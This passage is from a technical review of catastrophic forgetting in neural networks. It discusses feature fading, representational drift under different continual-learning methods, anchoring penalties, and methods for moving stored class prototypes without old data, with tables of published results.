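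Accuracy on old tasks fell, while the features' overlap barely changed. The features' vectors shrank, and the old heads responded to them more weakly. To test whether the old heads were merely misaligned with the features, the researchers built new heads from the current decoder vectors, weighted by their original importance. The new heads restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, so the researchers conclude that the fading of features caused most of the forgetting.

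That conclusion needs qualifying, because shrinking all of a task's features equally doesn't change predictions unless the head's constants then change which class scores highest. Otherwise, fading reduces accuracy only if the features shrink relative to other features or to noise. A trained probe might also have found a better head than the one built by hand.

The pattern varied with depth and setting. In two earlier layers, features grew longer and gained capacity during training. In a class-incremental version of the experiment, features faded less but overlapped more.

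#### Fading that comes from the crosscoder

Part of the fading could be an artefact. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of a small language model. The first crosscoder used a common sparsity penalty on the lengths of its decoder vectors. The penalty could shrink a vector to zero even though the feature was still in the representation. In other cases, different latents had taken over the same feature. A crosscoder that instead kept only the strongest latents in each batch, with no length penalty, largely avoided both errors.

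The vision-transformer study combines the two designs, with a fixed number of latents and a small length penalty, so it's unclear how far the problem applies. Minder and colleagues offer a check. For each latent, they find the multiple of its decoder vector from one model that best fits the other model's representations:

$$\min_s\sum_x\bigl\|\,s\,u_i(x)\,d_i-z(x)\bigr\|^2.$$

They do the same for the model the vector came from and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 1 would show that an apparently faded feature is still there. A low ratio could mean that the feature has either faded or rotated.

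### A fixed dictionary for the old task

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) ask whether a network still holds information about an old task in a usable form after it learns new ones. They fit a sparse autoencoder to the network's representations of a task's images just after it has learned that task, then freeze the autoencoder so that its dictionary serves as a fixed coordinate system. They then pass images from the old task through each later version of the network and the frozen autoencoder to see which latents still respond.

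They call the latents *concepts*, though each is only an approximation of a recurring visual pattern. A concept counts as active if it exceeds its average level in at least 5% of the old task's training images. The researchers also fit a linear map from the later representations of those images back to the original ones and apply it to test images. After later training, a concept can have five outcomes:

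- *Retained*: it's still active.
- *Seemingly deleted*: it's no longer active in the raw representation.
- *Recovered*: it was seemingly deleted, but becomes active again after the linear map.
- *Decodable*: the map doesn't bring it back, but a classifier trained on the later representation can still predict it to some extent.
- *Lost*: the map doesn't bring it back, and the classifier fails completely.

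A classifier fails completely here if its F1 score is 0. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

The researchers trained ResNet-18s in task-incremental learning on three benchmarks: CIFAR-10 in two tasks of five classes, 40 Tiny-ImageNet classes in two tasks, and all 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes in ten tasks. They compared plain fine-tuning, LwF, EWC and DER++, a replay method that also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on the stored images. The table shows the accuracy of the original heads on CIFAR-10.

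| Training method | First task, after learning it | First task, after the second task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |

EWC has no old task to protect during the first task, so its low starting accuracy probably comes from different training settings. This makes its features hard to compare with those of the other methods.

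#### What the linear map brought back

Plain fine-tuning and EWC seemed to delete the most concepts, and DER++ and LwF fewer. In most settings, the linear map reactivated a large share of them. With LwF on the short Tiny-ImageNet sequence, almost none remained deleted after mapping. The map also restored most of the accuracy of probes trained on the original representation, but it restored all of it only with LwF. A small nonlinear network did no better in most cases, and at best brought back one to three more concepts. A larger network might recover more.

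The methods differed more over ten tasks. Deletion rose with each new task under all four, though the linear map still reversed much of it. With LwF, the map restored probe accuracy almost equally well throughout, and the classifiers predicted the deleted concepts nearly as well at the end as at the start. Both measures declined with fine-tuning and DER++. DER++ still had better head accuracy than LwF on the long sequence, so good predictions don't require the old features to stay in place.

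Filus and colleagues found no lost concepts, but their threshold for counting a concept as decodable is so low that this result was almost inevitable. If a concept occurs in 5% of images, a classifier that guesses by coin toss has an F1 of about 0.09, which is enough to pass. The scores are more informative, and some were low, such as an F1 of 0.28 for a latent that responded to a mixture of cats and cars.

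### Why recovery falls as tasks accumulate

A linear map can reverse any rotation and any change of scale that leaves a feature distinguishable, but it can't separate two features that now share one direction or recover a feature lost in noise. Filus and colleagues suggest that longer training leads to either more complicated drift or partial erasure, but they don't determine which.

Repeated fading would be enough to produce a decline. Suppose a feature has variance 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 covers its direction, and every task halves the feature's length. The best linear readout then explains this share of its variation:

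| Later tasks | Length of the feature vector | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 28% |

After one task, the map undoes nearly all the damage by doubling the signal. After three tasks, the noise is stronger than the feature, and the map amplifies both equally. Overlap can accumulate similarly as new features fill the remaining directions. A feature may not decline steadily, because the network recomputes its representation from the image, and a later task can strengthen an old feature again. LwF probably avoids most of the decline because it trains the network throughout to reproduce the old outputs, which depend on the old features.

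The linear map is a diagnostic because fitting it requires the old task's images. Methods for moving stored prototypes fit similar maps using new images instead.

### Which features are most at risk?

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, used synthetic data in which they knew every feature. In two of their settings, a fixed random network turned 50 features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and another fixed network assigned each combination of features to one of 25 classes. A trainable encoder then compressed the signals to nine or five numbers before classifying them. Each task used its own set of features, and the network trained with replay.

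At intervals, the researchers passed a signal containing a single feature through the encoder. They measured its *representation strength* $R$, the length of the resulting vector $w_i$, and its overlap with the others,

$$S=\sum_{j\neq i}(w_j^\top v_i)^2,$$

where $v_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length one. These combine into the capacity from the earlier study, since $C_i=R^2/(R^2+S)$.

Rarer features overlapped more. Overlap dipped at the start of each task and then grew. But a dip in $S$ doesn't prove that features became better separated, because $S$ also falls if all the vectors shrink.

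To find out what makes features fade, Wasilewski and colleagues fitted an equation for the rate of change of $R$, using $R$, $S$ and the time since the feature first appeared. Weak features with high overlap lost the most strength, while strong features lost little even when they overlapped. Overlap also weakened features more soon after they first appeared. The fitted coefficients varied between runs, but the signs of the main effects didn't.

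The tasks also had a higher *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions over which a task's vectors spread, when features occurred more rarely. Individual features can therefore overlap heavily even when the tasks' vectors spread broadly across the available space.

Old features weakened even though different tasks never shared features, which is the best case in the feature-reader model. This finding is compatible with that model because the features in this setup reach the encoder already mixed together and pass through several shared layers. The study measures forgetting only as a loss of feature strength, not as a loss of accuracy on old tasks, so the weakest features may not have mattered to the classifier.

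### Lost or only moved?

The vision-transformer study attributes forgetting to fading, while Filus and colleagues find that most of the old structure survives. Much of this disagreement comes from their different tests. If a feature's vector shrinks to half its length, the vision-transformer study counts the feature as faded. In a fixed dictionary, the feature's latent may drop below the threshold, and the feature then seems deleted. The linear map doubles the vector, and the same feature counts as recovered. Moderate fading is movement that a new readout can reverse, and only severe fading or merging destroys the feature. Results from the artificial world suggest that weak, overlapping features are destroyed first.

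Recovery also doesn't prove that the network remembers anything specific to the old task, since a network that never trained on it might represent brown fur just as well. None of these three studies compared individual features against Hess and colleagues' control, a second network that skips the task.

#### How much depends on the dictionary

The two findings on real images depend on a learned dictionary of features, unlike the finding from the artificial world. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For a large autoencoder trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from 96 autoencoders fitted to one layer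 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and the features that reappeared almost every time contributed most of the reconstruction. The unstable features differed individually, but together they covered much the same directions in every run.

Seed dependence can't make features appear to move when the dictionary is frozen, but it affects which concepts Filus and colleagues count. They found similar results over ten runs and several autoencoder settings, but ran these checks only on LwF with the short Tiny-ImageNet sequence, one of the cases with the least forgetting. Their dictionaries explained at least about 60% of the variation in the representations, so a sizeable part of what changed could lie outside them.

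Fitting a crosscoder is also difficult because the networks may have little in common. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints of language models during pretraining and found that more latents never activated when the checkpoints were further apart. Masip and colleagues call their transformer results preliminary and haven't tested how much these vary with the crosscoder. Fitting several crosscoders to the same networks would show whether the same features fade each time. Even if the individual latents differ between fits, the groups of directions they span may still give a consistent result.

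## How far do representations move under different training methods, and does holding them still help?

When a network learns new classes, its features for old images move by an amount that depends on the layer and the training method. If this movement causes forgetting, penalising it should help. Two studies from August 2026 tried this, and their results seem to conflict.

### Which layers change most

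Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained several kinds of image classifier on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate head for each task. Three tests suggested that the later layers, those closest to the output, cause most of the forgetting:

- *Similarity.* They compared the features of first-task images before and after the second task. CKA stayed high in the early layers and fell sharply in the later ones.
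- *Freezing.* Freezing the earliest layers during the second task barely reduced accuracy on that task, so it could reuse their features.
- *Resetting.* After the second task, they returned blocks of layers to their weights from the end of the first. Resetting the last layers restored more first-task accuracy than resetting the earliest ones.

Resetting gives the best evidence because it shows how the changed weights affected accuracy. CKA can fall for harmless reasons, and the freezing test measures accuracy on the new task, not the old one.

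In the conference version, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) also asked where the old features go. They took the $k$ main directions of variation of two sets of features, as the columns of $V$ and $U$, and measured the overlap

$$\frac{1}{k}\|V^\top U\|_F^2,$$

which is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the later layers, the features of first-task images ended up closer to the directions used by the second task than to their own earlier directions.

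EWC, replay and synaptic intelligence (a weight penalty similar to EWC) all made the later layers more stable. Tasks continued to share directions in the last layers under the two weight penalties, but shared fewer under replay. According to the 2020 version, weight orthogonalization can also prevent forgetting, however much the later layers change.

Forgetting also depends on how similar the tasks are. Ramasesh and colleagues analysed a network whose features stay frozen after the first task while its last layer keeps training. In this network, training on a new image changes the output for an old one only as far as their features overlap, so tasks with no overlap cause no forgetting. If the two tasks are identical, the features overlap completely, but training on the second doesn't conflict with what the network learned from the first. Forgetting is therefore worst for tasks of intermediate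 similarity. The same pattern appeared in experiments that gradually blended one task's data into the other's.

#### Wider networks and larger images

In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a larger network, VGG-19, on the same kind of CIFAR-10 split. They divided the network at the layer where a linear probe reaches about 95% of the final accuracy, saved both parts after each task, and recombined them. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) repeated the test with a ResNet-18 on two tasks of 50 ImageNet classes, at two image sizes. The table shows accuracy on the first task.

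| Early layers saved after | Later layers saved after | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 32-pixel images | ResNet-18, 224-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 92.0% | 64.0% | 74.4% |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 92.5% | 37.6% | 54.3% |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 50.7% | 29.8% | 21.6% |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 50.8% | 20.4% | 20.4% |

In VGG-19 the later layers were interchangeable, and the early layers caused all the forgetting. In the ResNet the later layers mattered, since replacing them lost 20 to 26 points. The 2024 paper takes this as support for Ramasesh and colleagues. But restoring the old later layers on top of the new early ones recovered only 9 points for small images and 1 for large ones, while restoring the old early layers recovered 17 and 34. The "early" part of the ResNet was 13 or 14 of its 17 layers, so this test gives little information about where within them the damage lies.

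Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to spare capacity, because Ramasesh and colleagues used a VGG-13 at a quarter of its normal width. A network with more layers than it needs builds its features in the early layers and uses the later ones only to compress them, which works equally well for both tasks. Even in VGG-19, the later layers were no longer interchangeable when one task had three classes and the other seven.

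CKA shows where the features change, while the swapping tests show which weights are responsible. Features in later layers can change a lot even if those layers' weights hardly do, because their inputs from earlier layers have changed.

#### Sensitive layers

A layer that changes little can still do a lot of damage. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, bound the rise in the old task's loss after a small weight change by

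$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_\ell s_\ell\,\|\Delta\theta_\ell\|^2,$$

where $\Delta\theta_\ell$ is the change in layer $\ell$ and $s_\ell$ measures how steeply the loss curves in that layer's most sensitive direction. In a pre-trained ResNet-50, $s_\ell$ was 3,167 for the first stage of layers and 23.5 for the head. The head's weights could therefore move about 12 times as far as the first stage's for the same contribution to the bound.

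They conclude that training should protect the early layers strongly and let the later ones move. The gains were small. In a vision transformer pre-trained with labels, scaling the learning rate this way raised final accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks from 91.35% to 91.80%, but it didn't help with a different pre-training. In a small network trained from scratch, an EWC penalty that was stronger on the early layers raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 59.8%, but forgetting was lowest when the penalty was uniform or stronger on the later layers. The bound also assumes that layers don't interact, but the researchers measured strong interactions in every network.

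So the rule to protect early layers suits pre-trained networks best, while the 2020 finding best suits small networks trained from scratch. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) treats the number of trainable layers as an experimental variable because it affects both how much a network can still learn and how easily new training overwrites its old features.

### Four training methods, one probe set

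Van der Veldt and colleagues see weight penalties such as EWC's as incompatible with drift, but predicted that drift could coexist with replay and with methods that preserve a network's outputs. With replay, the later layers keep receiving old examples, so they can adjust as the earlier layers change. Si and Qin tested these predictions on the 20 ImageNet tasks they used for their UMAP figure, with a fixed probe set from the first task.

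They compared plain fine-tuning, EWC, LwF and replay in a task-incremental setting with five classes per task, training ten ResNet-18s from scratch for each condition. The replay buffer held 300 images per class, so by the last task it contained 28,500 old images.

- *Plain fine-tuning* learned each new task and quickly lost the earlier ones.
- *EWC* kept the features almost frozen, and the network learned later tasks poorly.
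- *LwF* kept more of the old tasks than fine-tuning and still learned new ones. Its features drifted at an intermediate rate.
- *Replay* kept the old tasks best and learned well throughout. Its features nonetheless drifted steadily, and the similarity between two checkpoints fell as the number of tasks between them grew.

In the methods that both learned and drifted, the later layers changed faster than the early ones.

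With replay, much of the drift preserved the arrangement of the images relative to one another. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97, and it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. Correlations between an image's old and new features fell much more. Si and Qin don't describe correcting CKA for small probe sets, and five classes supply few held-out images, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

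The first stage didn't fit the pattern. Its CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints and varied widely between networks, possibly because early features are very similar across images. CKA subtracts what the images have in common, so it would then depend on small differences that change easily.

#### Recurrent networks

Si and Qin repeated the comparison with a recurrent network, which processes input step by step and carries an internal state between steps. The network had 256 hidden units and learned 18 short tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. In some, it must respond in the direction of a stimulus or in the opposite direction, sometimes after a delay. The replay buffer held 300 trials from each earlier task.

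With plain training, accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. With replay, it was at least 95% for almost every task at every checkpoint, although the internal activity kept changing. The activity of all units over a whole trial correlated at 0.59 between checkpoints 17 tasks apart. Each unit's average activity was more stable (about 0.63) than its time course within the trial (about 0.43). Part of that difference is expected, because averaging over a trial hides any change in timing.

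EWC and LwF didn't work reliably enough in the recurrent network for a useful comparison, so the ranking of the four methods comes only from the image classifiers. The comparison doesn't show that EWC necessarily freezes a network, because Si and Qin used one very strong penalty and added a new term for every earlier task. They didn't match the methods for accuracy on old tasks, accuracy on new tasks or how far the weights moved, so they describe EWC as a reference for freezing rather than a fair competitor.

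### Replay with the old features held still

To vary drift without changing the training method, Si and Qin added a penalty to replay. After the first task they saved the outputs $r_1^\ell(x)$ of stages 3 and 4 for a set of first-task images. During every later task, the network minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}+\lambda_a\,\Bigl\langle \frac{\|r^\ell(x)-r_1^\ell(x)\|^2}{\overline{\|r_1^\ell\|^2}}\Bigr\rangle,$$

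where the angle brackets denote an average over images and the two stages, and the bar an average over images. As $\lambda_a$ grew, the features drifted less, accuracy on the first task stayed about the same, and the network learned new tasks less well. They measured new learning by *forward accuracy*, the best accuracy the network reached on each task while training on it, averaged over tasks.

This is an example of the trade-off between stability and plasticity. A network must change to learn, but if it changes freely, it overwrites what it learned before. In a single linear layer, $z=Ah$, keeping the features of an old image with input $h'$ fixed means that any change to $A$ must have no effect on $h'$. If $c$ is the cosine between $h'$ and a new image's input $h$, a change of a given size can then move the new image's features only $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as far as it otherwise could. That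 is 87% as far for $c=0.5$ and 44% for $c=0.9$. Each further old image with a linearly independent input removes another direction, and once the old inputs span the whole space, the layer can't change at all. A penalty also limits change, but less strictly than an exact constraint.

Si and Qin's penalty was demanding because it pulled about 75,000 numbers per image, the combined output of stages 3 and 4, toward values saved from a network that had learned only five classes. It also had little room to help, because replay already preserved the first task. The same images seem to have been used both to apply the penalty and to measure drift, so drift may have fallen less for other images of those classes.

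The researchers caution that the penalty may have hindered learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and that a better-designed penalty might hinder it less. Drift might help a network learn, or it might just be an unavoidable by-product of the weight changes that learning requires. The researchers also didn't vary the order of the tasks, and class-incremental learning may produce different drift.

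### Does movement give warning of forgetting?

Kazanskii (2026), in *Geometry of Forgetting*, studied movement one image at a time. The *representation flux* of an image is how far its features move from one training epoch to the next:

$$\Phi(x,t)=\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|,$$

where $z_t$ is the output of the last hidden layer after epoch $t$. The experiments were class-incremental and used replay with a small buffer. The main one used SplitMNIST (five tasks of two digits), with five epochs of training and 40 stored images per task.

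Flux peaked sharply at every task transition. Forgetting, the share of previously correct images that the network got wrong after the next epoch, peaked one epoch later. The delay was less clear on three other datasets.

The delay is weak evidence that flux gives early warning of forgetting. An epoch on SplitMNIST is about 47 updates, and the earlier work on task boundaries found that accuracy on old classes collapses within the first few updates. Much of the forgetting should therefore happen in the same epoch as the jump in flux. The definition of flux could also create an apparent delay, because it assigns the movement between epochs $t$ and $t+1$ to epoch $t$. If the plot assigns forgetting over the same interval to epoch $t+1$, simultaneous changes would appear one epoch apart.

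Kazanskii also tested how well flux identifies the individual images the network forgets. The measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen remembered one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Information about the image | SplitMNIST | SplitFashionMNIST | SplitCIFAR10 | SplitTinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How crowded its region of feature space is | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
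| Flux | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Flux, crowding and four related measures | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

SplitFashionMNIST uses small pictures of clothing instead of digits. Flux was fairly informative about forgetting on three datasets and useless on SplitTinyImageNet, the hardest. On the first three, images whose features moved far during an epoch were more likely to become misclassified during that epoch. The scores don't measure how well flux predicts later forgetting, because the movement and the forgetting happened over the same interval.

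A theorem in the paper helps to explain why the link is imperfect. Let $m$ be an image's margin, which is positive when the network classifies it correctly. Let $\Delta$ be how much the change in the head alters that margin if the features stay put, and let $L$ limit how fast the margin can change as the features move. The network can forget the image only if

$$L\,\Phi+\Delta\ge m.$$

If $L=1$, $m=2$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the features have to move by at least 1.5. If $m$ is only 0.4, the change in the head can be enough even if the features don't move. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an image's features can move a long way in a harmless direction.

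### Anchoring every stored image

Kazanskii then tried to reduce forgetting by limiting movement. The method, *FlowLess-R*, saves each image's features $\tilde z_i$ when the image enters the replay buffer, and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the image returns:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|z_i-\tilde z_i\|^2,$$

with $N$ replayed images in the batch. Despite its name, this doesn't penalise flux. Flux is movement over one epoch, while the penalty grows with the total distance from the saved position.

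Kazanskii tested strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, and measured forgetting as the drop from a task's highest accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over earlier tasks. With plain replay, the best strength cut forgetting from 32.7% to 24.0% on SplitMNIST, from 41.5% to 33.9% on SplitFashionMNIST, from 27.8% to 19.3% on SplitCIFAR10 and from 56.9% to 50.9% on SplitTinyImageNet. Final accuracy over all classes rose by 6.8 points on SplitMNIST and 6.1 on SplitFashionMNIST. It also rose by 1.8 points on SplitCIFAR10 and 2.4 on SplitTinyImageNet, but those gains weren't statistically significant.

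The two measures together also show how well the networks learned. If there are $T$ tasks,

$$\text{average peak accuracy}=\text{final accuracy}+\frac{T-1}{T}\times\text{forgetting},$$

because adding back what each task lost gives the highest accuracy it ever had. The last column of the table applies this formula to Kazanskii's figures, with $T=5$ and a penalty strength of 1. DER++ is the replay method that also reproduces its earlier outputs.

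| Dataset and method | Forgetting, without → with penalty | Final accuracy, without → with penalty | Average peak accuracy, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitMNIST, plain replay | 32.7 → 24.0 | 73.0 → 79.8 | 99.1 → 99.0 |
| SplitFashionMNIST, plain replay | 41.5 → 33.9 | 64.7 → 70.9 | 98.0 → 97.9 |
| SplitCIFAR10, plain replay | 27.8 → 20.4 | 37.8 → 39.6 | 60.0 → 55.9 |
| SplitCIFAR10, DER++ | 25.8 → 13.6 | 43.2 → 49.3 | 63.8 → 60.1 |

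The penalty did not reduce accuracy on the two easy datasets, but there was little room for a drop when the network only had to learn two simple new classes at a time. On SplitCIFAR10, peak accuracy fell by about four points. On SplitTinyImageNet, DER++ forgot much less with the penalty (26.8% against 45.1%) and ended with higher accuracy (18.1% against 13.2%), but its average peak accuracy fell by about 10 to 12 points for any number of tasks from 5 to 20.

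Some of this fall may come from removing a bias toward new classes rather than from worse learning. In class-incremental tests, a network that assigns almost every image to the newest classes reaches high peak accuracy on each new task. A penalty that keeps the old classes competitive removes this bias and so lowers the peak. These results are therefore consistent with impaired new learning but don't prove it.

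With plain replay on SplitTinyImageNet, the penalty's effect varied erratically with its strength. Forgetting was 50.9%, 54.6%, 56.7% and 52.6% at the four strengths, against 56.9% without a penalty, so choosing the best strength probably overstates the benefit.

The penalty's effect also depends on which layers it holds still. On SplitMNIST, holding only the last of the three hidden layers gave an accuracy of 78.3%, averaged over penalty strengths. Holding only the first or only the second gave about 73%, the same as no penalty, and holding all three gave 75.8%.

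Kazanskii also found further gains from combining the penalty with ER-ACE, which normally keeps the loss on new images from pushing on the old classes. As the paper describes its version, however, that loss leaves out only classes that haven't arrived yet, so the push remains. Without the penalty, this version performed almost identically to plain replay, with forgetting of 32.7% for both on SplitMNIST. We therefore can't tell from this test whether anchoring adds anything to the original ER-ACE.

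### Do the two results conflict?

Si and Qin found that holding features in place harms new learning, while Kazanskii found that it raises final accuracy. But they ran quite different tests.

| | Si and Qin | Kazanskii |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at test time | Among the five classes of a known task | Among all classes so far |
| Stored images per class | 300 | 20 on SplitMNIST, 200 on SplitCIFAR10 |
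| Images held still | Some from the first task | Every replayed image |
| Position they are held to | Where they were after the first task | Where they were after their own task |
| What the penalty holds | All outputs of two stages, about 75,000 numbers | The last features, 64 or 512 numbers |
| Forgetting without the penalty | Little | 28% to 57% |
| Measure of success | Best accuracy on each new task | Final accuracy and forgetting |

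Whether a penalty on movement helps probably depends most on how much the network forgets without it. Final accuracy reflects both how well a network learns each task and how much of that learning it keeps. If replay already preserves nearly everything, the penalty can only reduce what the network learns. If the network loses 30 points per task, learning slightly less but keeping more can raise final accuracy. The results on SplitCIFAR10 suggest this tradeoff, with lower peak accuracy but higher final accuracy.

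Buffer size alone doesn't explain the difference. On SplitMNIST and SplitFashionMNIST, the benefit of FlowLess-R shrank as the buffer grew, as expected if plain replay left less forgetting to repair. But on SplitTinyImageNet, the benefit grew with the buffer, up to 3,200 stored images per task. Kazanskii suggests that more stored images give the penalty more anchor points, but didn't test this.

The strengths of the two penalties can't be compared directly because Si and Qin divide the squared movement by the typical squared length of the features and Kazanskii doesn't. The same $\lambda$ therefore has a different effect in each network. Within each study, strength affected accuracy. Si and Qin's forward accuracy fell as the penalty grew, and on SplitMNIST final accuracy rose to 79.8% at a strength of 1, then fell to 78.4% at 3.

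### Is movement the cause?

Neither study shows that the movement itself causes forgetting or makes new learning possible. Flux and forgetting both rise at task boundaries, but a large gradient from the new classes would produce both by moving the old features and turning the head's weight vectors. Comparing images within one epoch removes the effect of timing, but images that the network represents poorly may both move more and be forgotten more easily.

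The two penalties are better evidence because the researchers set their strength themselves. The experiments show that adding a penalty changes forgetting or learning, but not that reduced movement is the reason. FlowLess-R gives the network an additional target for every replayed image, which might help in other ways, for instance by discouraging it from memorising the small buffer. Its reported results are accuracy and forgetting, so they don't show how far it reduced the movement of representations of images outside the buffer. In Si and Qin's experiment, drift and learning increased together as a single penalty was varied, so the effect of drift can't be separated from the effects of everything else that the penalty restricts.

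Si and Qin propose a sharper test that would vary drift while matching old-task accuracy, new-task accuracy and the distance the weights move. Another test could separate harmful from harmless movement. A penalty that lets the features rotate, as long as the head rotates with them, would permit much of the drift that replay produces. If it protected the old classes as well as FlowLess-R does and interfered less with new learning, the position of the features would matter less than their relation to the head.

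## Can a stored prototype be moved to its class's new position without the old data?

Correcting a stale stored mean is only worth attempting if the old classes are still separate at their new positions.

Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 in ten equal tasks and followed the classes of the first two and the first three tasks to the end. They classified images by the nearest class mean, using four kinds of mean:

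- *Naive* means, computed when a class arrives and never changed.
- *Corrected* means, moved after every task by a method that uses no old images.
- *Oracle* means, recomputed after every task from all the old training images.
- *Joint* means, taken from a network trained on all the classes so far at once.

By the end, accuracy with the naive means was far below accuracy with the joint means, and the oracle means closed most of the gap. This held whether the network was trained with LwF or with CaSSLe, which learns features from a sequence of tasks without labels. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from misplaced prototypes. However, both training methods limit changes to the features, so correcting the prototypes might recover less accuracy after plain fine-tuning.

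### What the new images reveal

After training on task $t$, the system still has that task's images and can keep a copy of the previous feature extractor. Passing one of these images $x_i$ through both the previous and current extractors gives its old features $z_i^{t-1}$ and its new features $z_i^t$. The problem is to infer from these pairs how the features of earlier classes, whose images are no longer available, have moved.

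*Semantic Drift Compensation* (SDC), the 2020 method of Yu and colleagues, assumes that an old class moves like the new images that lie near it. It averages their drift vectors, with more weight on images closer to the stored mean $m_c$:

$$\hat\Delta_c=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^t-z_i^{t-1})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i^{t-1}-m_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The stored mean then moves to $m_c+\hat\Delta_c$. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

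*Learnable Drift Compensation* (LDC), the method of Gomez-Villa and colleagues, fits one linear map $P$ from all the old features to all the new ones and applies it to every stored mean:

$$\min_P\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|P z_i^{t-1}-z_i^t\|^2,\qquad m_c\leftarrow P\,m_c.$$

For example, suppose training rotates a two-dimensional feature space by 90 degrees. Two new images show the following movement:

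| | Before | After | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New image 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| New image 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Old class mean (hidden from the system) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Both new images start at a distance of 1 from the old prototype at (1, 0), so SDC weights them equally whatever the value of $\sigma$. Their average drift is (−2, 1), which moves the prototype to (−1, 1). This is 1 away from the true mean at (0, 1), compared with 1.41 before the move. The only linear map that fits both images is the rotation, which sends the old prototype exactly to the true mean.

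The averaging goes wrong because, in a rotation, points in different places move in different directions. If the features change from $z$ to $Az$, and the weighted average of the new images' old positions is $\bar z$, the error in the corrected prototype is

$$(A-I)(\bar z-m_c).$$

The error disappears if the new images are centred on the old prototype. Here they are centred on (1.5, 0.5).

A linear map isn't always better than averaging. If training had shifted every point by (0, 3), averaging would have been exact, while the linear map that fits the two images would send (1, 0) to (1, 1.5) instead of (1, 3). A map with a constant term could represent the shift, but fitting it would take a third image. On ten-task CIFAR-100, adding a constant made little difference, with LDC reaching 45.4% without it and 45.2% with it.

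A linear map also saves memory, because mapping a class's mean gives the same result as mapping each of its features and averaging them. Gomez-Villa and colleagues got 35.05% accuracy when they stored and mapped 500 features per class, and 35.0% when they stored and mapped only the mean.

### Other ways to use the same pairs

Several later methods change which images are averaged, or what the average is used to move. Xu and Krawczyk describe them in a common notation in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*.

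*Adversarial Drift Compensation* (ADC, 2024) reduces the distance between $\bar z$ and $m_c$. It alters new images until the old feature extractor places them near an old prototype, then uses their drift to move that prototype. In the example, an image altered until its old features were (1, 0) would drift by (−1, 1), which is the correct drift. However, an altered image may share the old class's features under the old network without resembling the class, and the new network may then move its features differently.

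*Elastic Feature Consolidation* (EFC, 2024) keeps SDC's weighted average but computes the weights with a different distance. It replaces $\|v\|^2$ with $v^\top E\,v$, where the matrix $E$ estimates how much each direction in feature space matters to the previous task. If only the first feature mattered, new image 1 would be at distance zero from the old prototype and get more weight than new image 2. The prototype still moves by an average of drift vectors, so a rotation causes the same kind of error. EFC also uses $E$ during training to limit drift in the directions that matter most.

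*AdaGauss* (2024) fits a map as LDC does, but stores a covariance matrix as well as a mean for each class. It draws artificial features from the class's stored Gaussian distribution, maps them, and computes a new mean and covariance from the results. For a linear map $A$ without a constant, this amounts to

$$m_c\leftarrow A\,m_c,\qquad \Sigma_c\leftarrow A\,\Sigma_c A^\top.$$

The covariance matters if the classifier measures distance relative to a class's spread. Suppose the old class in the example had a standard deviation of 2 along the first feature and 0.2 along the second. The rotation swaps these values, so an image at (0, 3) is one standard deviation from the new mean. If the classifier still used the old covariance, it would place the image ten standard deviations away.

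### How much the first corrections gained

Yu and colleagues tested SDC on networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on six tasks of bird or flower photographs. The table shows average accuracy after the last task. The last row is for a network frozen after the first task, which needs no correction.

| Training method | Birds, uncorrected | Birds, SDC | Flowers, uncorrected | Flowers, SDC |
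|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.4% | 49.3% | 29.1% | 35.3% |
| LwF | 51.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| EWC | 54.2% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 83.9% |
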